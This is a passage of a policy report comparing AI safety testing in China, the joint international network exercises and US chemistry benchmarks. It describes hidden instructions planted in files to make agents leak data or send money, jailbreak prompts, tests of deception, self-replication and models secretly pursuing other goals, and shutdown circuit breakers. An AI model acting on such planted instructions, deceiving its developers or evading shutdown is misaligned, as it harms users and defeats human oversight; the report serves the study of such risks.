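Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting material from a website or other source, the provider checks a random sample and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It repeats the check after collection. Staff then read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable. Automated tools check at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must pass.

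To test the model itself, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank, and staff check the answers by hand. The provider also runs automated checks with keyword lists and classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a provider can't pass by placing a filter between the model and the user.

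The provider tests refusals with two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model should refuse, and the other contains questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second, so a chatbot that refuses every political question will fail.

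These scores are imprecise. A model can make up to 15 mistakes on 300 questions and still pass. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% will pass about 57% of the time, depending on which questions come up. Providers also write their own questions and should update them at least monthly, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Allowing one bad answer in ten may be reasonable for offensive content, which does most of its harm when there is a lot of it. It would be far too lenient for weapons, where a single correct answer could be enough to cause serious harm. Regulators therefore couldn't turn the present system into a weapons test just by adding a 32nd risk to the list.

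### Dangerous capabilities in the two documents

In the general provisions of its 2024 requirements, TC260 tells providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. But these provisions are in chapter 4, and the compulsory assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a provider could complete every required test without examining any of these dangers.

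The 2025 standard omits the passage. A provider might still include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or national security, and a strict regulator might expect one. But such a question would measure the model's safeguards rather than its capability, as the American biology test of GLM-5.2 did.

The standard does cover two subjects that Western governments mostly neglect: backdoors and testing in multiple languages. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, whereas CAISSI's mandate mentions backdoors only in adversaries' systems. The standard doesn't specify how to inspect for backdoors, although hidden triggers are hard to find. The question banks should also cover every language that the service supports. Neither CAISSI's mandate nor the EU's Code includes this provision, although the Chinese questions test only for prohibited or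 faulty content.

### How binding are the tests?

SAMR classifies GB/T 45654-2025 as a recommended standard, not a mandatory one, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing process for public services. In the 2024 document, the list of risks is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements, but in the SAMR standard the list and the test methods are in appendices marked "for reference". The main text still includes the 90% passing score, but not the size of the question banks or the refusal rates.

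Providers can do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. The 2024 requirements include signatures from the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal review. Providers can use alternative measures if they can prove that these work as well. A provider that misses some requirements reports that it has partially met them, and the document doesn't specify what the regulator will do next. In a note to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

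The standard is also narrow in scope, applying mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It covers a weak chatbot with millions of users but not a model that a company uses only internally, however good that model is at hacking. The content tests would therefore not have applied to a Chinese equivalent of the testing incidents that led the AI Office to question OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard also appears not to cover developers that publish a model's weights without offering a service, and several of China's best models have published weights.

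### Framework 2.0

China's official list of AI risks is much broader than its list of required tests. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. The framework covers nearly 30 risks, including job losses, flaws that spread through open-source models, misuse of weapons knowledge and loss of human control, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The first version, from 2024, already covered loss of human control over AI and access to nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

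On weapons, the 2025 framework covers nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. It describes one route to misuse, in which extremists obtain knowledge through a model's ability to retrieve outside documents. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but a model with search tools could still retrieve documents it wasn't trained on. Testing the finished model with those tools on would show whether the problem remained.

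To address loss of control, the framework recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that operators have circuit breakers for extreme situations. A regulator could check that a shutdown mechanism exists without learning whether the model would try to get around it. AISI runs propensity tests to try to answer that sort of question.

None of this is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to voluntary American guidance, but they expect China to turn it into technical standards and regulation much faster. After the first framework, TC260 took four months to publish a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, covering the labelling of AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks by a system's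 intelligence, use and scale. Such grades could eventually determine which models need a dangerous-capability test, but someone would still need to write that test.

The national standard on content could not have filled this gap, because SAMR issued it five months before Framework 2.0 appeared. China now has a Framework 3.0, with a separate scheme for managing the risks of AI agents (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026)). Like its predecessors, Framework 3.0 is a governance framework, and there is no evidence that it has led to a compulsory test.

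### Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed Chinese tests of dangerous capabilities. It follows a risk management framework it wrote with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in AI safety. Under the framework, the lab assesses where people use a model, who might cause harm with it and what the model enables them to do. The framework defines unacceptable outcomes as red lines and early warnings as yellow lines. A model in the green zone can go into routine use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger protections, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its developer has reduced the risk.

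The first results came out in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini. No model reached the red zone in any area, but the results varied by danger:

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
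| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

The laboratory also tested collusion, in which several agents work together to commit fraud, but did not assign it a zone.

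The biology and chemistry result is the most interesting for international comparison because CAISI has published no such result for chemistry. The laboratory tested whether models could find errors in biological laboratory protocols, what they knew about biological and chemical hazards, and whether they refused improper requests. The researchers draw cautious conclusions and say firmer ones would need more detailed threat modelling.

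Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the tests for 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. It covered hacking, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication, but did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests. The laboratory's weapons results therefore date from mid-2025, before several generations of more capable models were released.

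The new hacking test, PACEbench, has 32 practice environments. In 17, an agent attacks a single machine with a real, publicly known flaw. Some of the others mix vulnerable machines with secure ones, so the agent has to work out where to attack. Others require it to break into one machine to reach the next. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 80 steps on the single-machine tasks and 150 on the rest.

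| Model | Developer | Single machines solved, of 17 | Overall score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 10 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 7 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 6 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 6 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 7 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 8 | 0.161 |

The overall scores are somewhat uncertain because the report is inconsistent about three environments with active defences. The table shows some success for three models in these environments, but the text says that every model failed. Leaving them out does not change the order of the top three models. A Chinese laboratory thus found the best Chinese models behind the best American ones at hacking, as the British and American institutes did with later models. However, the Chinese models Qwen3-max, Doubao and GLM-4.7 all scored slightly higher than the American model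 Gemini 3 Pro.

Liu and colleagues found in their report that no model could complete a full chain of attacks across a network. That finding is now outdated, since two models completed one of AISI's simulated attacks within months. Those models were stronger than the ones in the report, but the step limits in the Shanghai tests may also have lowered the scores.

The other tests were closer to research than to routine measurement. The researchers found that training a model on data in which only 1–5% of the examples were flawed could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. To study self-replication, they tested how agents behaved when threatened with termination. They also studied agents that develop unsafe behavior as they add to their own memory and tools, and found that reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection.

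The heading "uncontrolled AI research and development" is somewhat misleading, because the tests under it don't measure how well a model can do an AI researcher's job. In the 2025 report, the laboratory describes the test as a search for models that appear to accept their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. The 2026 version examines changes in agents' behaviour. Both are relevant to loss of control.

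### Open-weight models

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, published a companion framework for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adopts the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, which cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious triggers for open models than for closed ones, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

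This argument is sensible, and Z.ai, which releases powerful open models, helped write it. But the framework is voluntary, and following it could delay a release while competitors go ahead. Z.ai's participation is better evidence of what its staff consider good practice than of what the company will do when a model approaches a yellow line.

The framework also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that open release makes worse, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence of such an effect. They say they will add the risk if the evidence changes. The omission is debatable, because a closed model has to steal its own weights before it can run elsewhere, while anyone, including an AI agent, can download an open one. But outside researchers can also study an open model much more thoroughly, which may help them find dangerous tendencies early.

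### Other testing bodies

This work also happens outside Shanghai. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have published a benchmark for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

China's nearest formal counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. It is much less prominent as a tester and appears to have made no model evaluations public under its own name. In 2025 Geopolitechs expected a new international body, WAIO, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, foreign institutes may end up dealing with a diplomatic organisation while the technical work continues in Shanghai and Beijing.

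It is harder to tell whether CAICT, the telecommunications academy under the industry ministry, tests for dangerous capabilities. A Chinese safety benchmark can consist entirely of questions about prohibited content, so the word "safety" in a title does not show that a benchmark tests for them. To be marked as covering dangerous capabilities, CAICT would need results that identify the models, the dangers and the scores, as the Shanghai reports do.

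Comparing the official texts with the Shanghai tests shows how little the required and voluntary work overlap.

| Capability | Where Chinese officials name it | In the 2025 standard | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 2024 requirements, as malware | No test | Tested in 2025 and 2026 |
| Biological | 2024 requirements and Framework 2.0 | No test | Tested in 2025 |
| Chemical | 2024 requirements and Framework 2.0 | No test | Tested in 2025 |
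| Radiological and nuclear | Framework 2.0, for nuclear weapons | No test | No test |
| Autonomous replication and evasion of oversight | 2024 requirements, as self-replication | No test | Tested in 2025 and 2026 |
| Automation of AI research | 2024 requirements, as self-modification | No test | Related behaviour only |
| Unsanctioned action and deception | 2024 requirements, as deception | No test | Tested in 2025 and 2026 |
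| Manipulation | 2024 requirements, as false information | Content only | Tested in 2025 and 2026 |
| Fraud and other crime | First governance framework, as deepfake scams | Illegal content only | Tested in 2025, as collusion |
| Foreign influence and hidden backdoors | 2025 standard, for backdoors | Regular inspection for backdoors | No test |
| Failures in languages other than English | 2025 standard | Content questions in each supported language | No test |

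If a state-backed laboratory counts as a public body, China gets the marks for testing and public reporting in most of these rows. It gets the mark for required tests only for backdoors and content, including content in other languages.

### Promises in 2026

In early November 2026, China's planning agency promised safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to deployment. The standards are partly meant to address the possibility that AI could escape human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg and others. Officials also described planned legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, but they gave no timetable and published no finished rules. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried an essay on the risk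 of losing control of AI. It may make stricter rules easier for officials to propose, but it has no legal force.

Covering development would be a real change, because the existing content tests concern services for the public. A standard that applied during development could reach models that companies use only internally. But it could also consist mostly of rules on data security and record-keeping, which would also fit the description "from development to deployment".

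China has many AI standards. An industry ministry official said in August that the country had nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026)). In late November, SAMR counted 78 international AI standards whose development China had led, on subjects including data governance, smart cities and manufacturing, as well as a proposed guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026)). Neither announcement mentions a duty to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

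The best evidence that no such duty exists for open models comes from Chinese developers. In November, Tse and colleagues, who include staff at Z.ai, wrote that risk management standards for frontier open-weight releases were "urgently needed" and that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to them. The Z.ai staff would probably have known if regulators had set such thresholds.

### Political control or convergence?

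Political control explains the required tests better than any other single motive. The standard targets services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Core values come first on its list of risks and require twice as many filter keywords per risk as discrimination. Sheehan and Singer likewise conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of Chinese AI regulation as a whole.

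China's list of 31 risks reflects more than an interest in censorship. Twenty-three of them fall outside the core values group, and many of these, such as privacy and age discrimination, also concern European regulators. Even the core values group includes terrorism and ethnic hatred alongside subversion and harm to the country's image. China also asks for tests of trade secrets and useless medical advice, which have little to do with censorship.

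The evidence for convergence comes from the voluntary work. The Shanghai framework's red lines closely match the four risks specified in the EU Code, although the Code also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers. The laboratory evaluates American models as well as Chinese ones, and in 2025 it used Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. These similarities make it easier for researchers in different countries to check one another's results.

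But these similarities are between researchers, who read the same papers and use the same tools, and are weaker evidence of the Chinese state's priorities. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China lagged behind America in evaluating frontier risks, and that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk. The Shanghai reports have since narrowed the gap in published tests, but they have not changed what a company must do before it launches a product.

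Agreeing on a passing score for a required frontier test would be much harder than writing the test, because a strict score could stop a leading Chinese company from releasing its best model. A lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the emergency response centre that later worked on Framework 2.0 both helped to draft the 2024 content requirements, and TC260 could ask them to write tests for hacking or weapons knowledge.

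## What do other countries test, and what is tested jointly?

When the smaller government testing bodies work together, they mostly test how AI behaves in ordinary use. They check whether safeguards that hold in English also hold in Korean or Kiswahili, and whether an AI agent reveals private details. Hacking is the only severe danger they test jointly. The Network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and none covered CBRN weapons or loss of control. These exercises show only part of each institute's work, because an institute can also test models on its own without publishing the results.

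### Japan and Singapore

J-AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, works for a large part of the Japanese government. According to J-AISI (2026), its structure includes 12 ministries and five research and technology organisations. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety.

J-AISI's criteria for checking systems built on language models cover qualities a buyer would look for, including explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability (J-AISI, 2026). Robustness comes closest to a misuse test, since it covers adversarial prompts as well as garbled or mistaken input. But a system could meet these four criteria and still write malware for someone who asked in plain language. In September 2025 J-AISI released free software for running safety evaluations, and the next month it set up a task force with several companies to improve the software.

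Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seems to have pushed Japan to focus on more severe risks. In June 2026 the government and some banks and other financial institutions gained access to the model to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Later that month the government released a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, which it had adopted only six months earlier. The draft gives J-AISI a larger role in evaluating advanced models, Computer Weekly reports. The access to Mythos is for defence, though, and a bank that uses the model to find holes in its own software doesn't measure how much it would help an attacker.

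Singapore's AI Safety Institute also concentrates on products. Its 2026 paper, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models. The distinction matters to any company that deploys a chatbot, because a bank's assistant may be able to look up customers' accounts even if the underlying model contains no private data. The Singaporean paper recommends testing in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

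On 12 June 2026, amid concern about Mythos, Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety and security of frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). The memorandum is a plan to work on methods, so it isn't enough on its own to mark Singapore as testing yet.

### South Korea, Canada, Australia, France and India

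South Korea's institute held its first joint technical workshop with J-AISI on 8 and 9 October 2026. According to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), the Korean side presented its work on model evaluation and multimodal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model through images or other media as well as text. This indicates what the institute is working on, but not which models it has tested or how they performed.

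Canada shows the widest gap between what a government worries about and what its institute has done in joint tests. Prime Minister Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, but Canada's recorded work in the joint exercises has mainly been on Cantonese and Farsi, with some analysis of hacking tests. That may change, because Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits both governments to regular exchanges about frontier capabilities and to "exploring" coordinated evaluations. They will share sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

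For the two exercises held in 2025, Australia relied on outside expertise from the national science agency's Data61 unit, a university institute and three specialist organisations, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This gives a small public body access to skills it couldn't easily hire. One of the three organisations, Mileva Security Labs, is clearly relevant to hacking.

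France's INESIA has both "evaluation" and "security" in its full name. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues each member's role in all three joint exercises, reports that INESIA supplied an internal hacking benchmark for the one in February 2025. INESIA has also published advice for evaluators with little money or time. It recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if the results give a reason to.

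India isn't a member of the Network, although members planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The joint exercises have included two Indian languages, but no Indian institute helped design or check the tests.

### The pilot of November 2024

The first exercise was a rehearsal to learn whether three governments could run the same test and get the same answer. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and the institutes knew that models already scored near the top on at least two of them.

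In a joint test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore at first reported a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, even though Singapore and the United States had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The teams shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's final answer and how long an answer it allowed. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

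The second disagreement, which debugging could not settle, was over scores on SQuAD2.0. This reading comprehension test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, so a model can lose points by making up an answer. Britain gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States asked the model to reason step by step, spent longer refining its instructions, and got 82.7. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the best the model can do. If the three governments had agreed to treat a score of 80 as dangerous, only the American test would have classed the model as dangerous.

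The American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, on its own. MMMLU covers 14 languages, and the model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Language became the main subject of the second exercise, in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the language strand, and Britain led a separate strand on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated these into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in the language then checked its judgements.

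On average, the human checkers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results for both models. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

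The AI judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and cautious, while the human checker thought its detail and tone encouraged the user to go ahead.

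Differences in law, as well as language, caused problems. The Canadian team translated prompts into Cantonese as written in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but its Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so helping to copy the poem would not have been wrong there.

The results come from a single run per language with few checkers, so small differences between languages mean little. A later test suggests the wider problem persists. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports putting 75 harmful requests to a small Llama model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The test took about two hours on a personal computer, so cost can't be a government's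 reason for skipping this kind of check. But an AI model labelled every answer, and the Network had found such judges unreliable outside English.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. Some directly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. In a third kind, the request was innocent but risky to carry out. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained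 a password. Counting translations, the agents faced about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. All their tools were simulated, so nobody was harmed when a fraud succeeded.

The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a best pass rate in any language of about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, and an average of about 40% in English. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or, on innocent but risky tasks, by being unable to work the tools, so the failure rate of about 60% in English doesn't measure how often the agents caused harm. A regulator would need to separate danger from overcaution and incompetence before acting on the results.

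One AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on about 23% of the tasks, and another on about 28%. Adan and colleagues report that disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya had little control over how the tests were scored, so the people best placed to notice these errors had little say in the design.

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and InterCode, two public benchmarks. They all began with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that this might not be true of stronger models, and later models did keep improving up to 50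 million tokens in its own cyber tests. The agents also ran into faults in the testing software on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan on language, UK on hacking | Singapore on fraud and leaks, UK on hacking |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language strand | Two unnamed agents in each strand |
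| Subjects | Mathematics, reading and multilingual ability | Five kinds of harmful request, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 in the language strand | 9 in the fraud and leaks strand |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | AI judge checked by people, in the language strand | Two AI judges and people for fraud and leaks, task completion for hacking |

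### Who ran the models

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without running a test. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools, while several others translated prompts or checked answers from models that others had run.

| Institute | Exercises in which it ran models | Main contributions on record |
|---|---|---|
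| Singapore | 3 | Led the work on language, fraud and leaks |
| Australia | 2 | Independent tests in Mandarin, hacking tests |
| Japan | 1 | Translation of the February 2025 prompts, independent tests in Japanese |
| South Korea | 1 | Variations in settings and model size |
| France | 1 | Internal hacking benchmark, new agent tasks |
| Canada | None recorded | Cantonese and Farsi, analysis of hacking tests |
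| Kenya | None recorded | Ten new fraud tasks, Kiswahili |

Kenya's researchers brought local concerns into the joint exercise by writing ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of dedicated computing power. A country in this position can get a risk onto the shared list without being able to test a new model for it the following year.

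Money explains only part of the pattern, because Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either. Adan and colleagues also caution that the published reports may omit some of the smaller partners' work, and that an institute may have chosen its role.

### Why these risks could be shared

Seah and colleagues chose fraud because criminals already use AI to write phishing emails, and leaks because companies are giving agents access to personal information. No government is likely to object to either choice. Both risks also matter to countries that buy AI without building frontier models, as most of the Network's members do.

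The material was easy to share as well. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and many of the models had open weights, so testers didn't need security clearance or a developer's permission. Smaller institutes could contribute language skills, since Singapore couldn't check answers in Farsi or Kiswahili without help. Hacking is a more severe danger, but testers can score it the same way whatever the local law, unlike fraud or copyright.

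Weapons tests have few of these advantages. A good question about nerve agents may itself be dangerous, and ten governments would have to protect it. In its 2026 paper on transparency, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods as openly as possible but withhold sensitive details, including CBRN and cyber datasets and what they learn about jailbreaks. Members could then share methods for a biological test while each government kept its questions private. The agreement between Britain and Canada to use Five Eyes channels suggests that a few close allies could also share what the full Network can't. Six of the Network's ten members, including Japan, Singapore and Kenya, are outside that alliance.

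### A new name and a guide to method

The Network dropped its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in December 2025. The UK government said the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measurement, to keep up with the pace of AI development, and described public trust as a way to speed adoption. The American centre took part because it wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

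The new name probably made it easier to keep the United States involved, because a government that dislikes the word "safety" can still support better measurement. But "safety" was also the only word in the old name that implied a shared worry. The joint exercises had already stopped before the name changed. When Adan and colleagues checked in October 2026, they found no published exercise after July 2025. Since the change, the Network has mainly produced guidance.

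In February 2026, members published a list of points on which they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages and cultures among these points. Members had not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, a high score on a chemistry test does not show how an AI system's chemistry skills could lead to harm. While this question remains open, members are unlikely to agree on which dangers to measure.

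In its guide to automated evaluation, which followed in July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also doesn't recommend any capability that everyone should test. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define what they want to measure and then find a benchmark that measures it. It gives the risk of cyber misuse as one possible reason for testing, alongside comparing models. The guide's other examples include graduate-level science questions and a tool for screening job applicants. The guide doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results.

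Two institutes could therefore follow the guide and have no test in common. One could measure a model's knowledge of pathogens and the other its ability to answer customers in French. The guide would still make each result easier to trust, because evaluators who follow it record their prompts and settings, and the pilot showed that differences in these can change a score. The members' next project is further guidance, especially on agents.

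### Two governments test Kimi K3

Britain and the United States went further in July 2026 and jointly tested one new model, Kimi K3, for hacking ability. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, before the weights were released. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, TechInformed reports.

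The institutes used two main tests. The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, gave that model 21.4% on the same benchmark. The difference from 24% is small, but it shows that scores from separate reports may not be directly comparable, even when the same institute is involved.

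The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with a foothold inside the network and could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

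Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, but NIST concludes from its one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it initial access. One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of how often such an attack would work, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The practice network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a route through it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

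The institutes could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how they had to host the model. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for other models draw on several kinds of task. The assessment also gives one joint set of results, so readers can't tell whether Britain and the United States would have reached the same figures separately. In the 2024 pilot, readers could compare three institutes' scores and see how much the results depended on the tester.

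Kimi K3 was unusually easy for the two governments to test together because both list hacking as a priority and testing a Chinese model raised no concerns about an American company's secrets. In 2024, the institutes had also jointly tested American models before their release, but the White House's short-lived request in September 2026 showed how easily such work could be interrupted.

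## Do national priorities really decide what gets tested?

National priorities are a good explanation for the subjects that only one or two governments test, such as Chinese political slant (tested in the United States) and fraud (tested in Britain). They are a weaker explanation for why so many testing bodies start with hacking and biology. Developers already worried about both dangers, researchers had already written tests for them, and computers can score many of the tests cheaply. A government's list of priorities may therefore match its tests without having caused them. The most useful cases for telling whether priorities decide what gets tested are those where they favor one test and cost or convenience favors another.

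### DualChem and the choice of chemistry

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is the best evidence that a government chose a subject deliberately. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, developed it with the American testing centre under a research agreement signed in February 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that Scale had asked which areas of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

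Scale AI might well have chosen a different subject. When it announced the partnership, it named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, and its earlier work on dangerous knowledge covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that CAISSI and other government experts informed the benchmark's scope and how it classifies questions.

DualChem's 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists wrote them, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Each question could come from an honest researcher or from someone making a weapon, whereas many safety benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests. Scale ran the benchmark on more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%.

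Scale also measured how much a model helps people. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one, an uplift of 16 percentage points. They already knew some chemistry, so the result is weak evidence about complete novices, and answering questions is much easier than making a compound. Even so, Scale's test comes closer to measuring uplift than the biology test in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, which measured only safeguards.

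The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' severity ratings also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

Because Scale ran these tests and published the scores itself, the United States does not get the mark for public reporting. It does get the mark for testing in chemistry if a research partner counts as a contractor.

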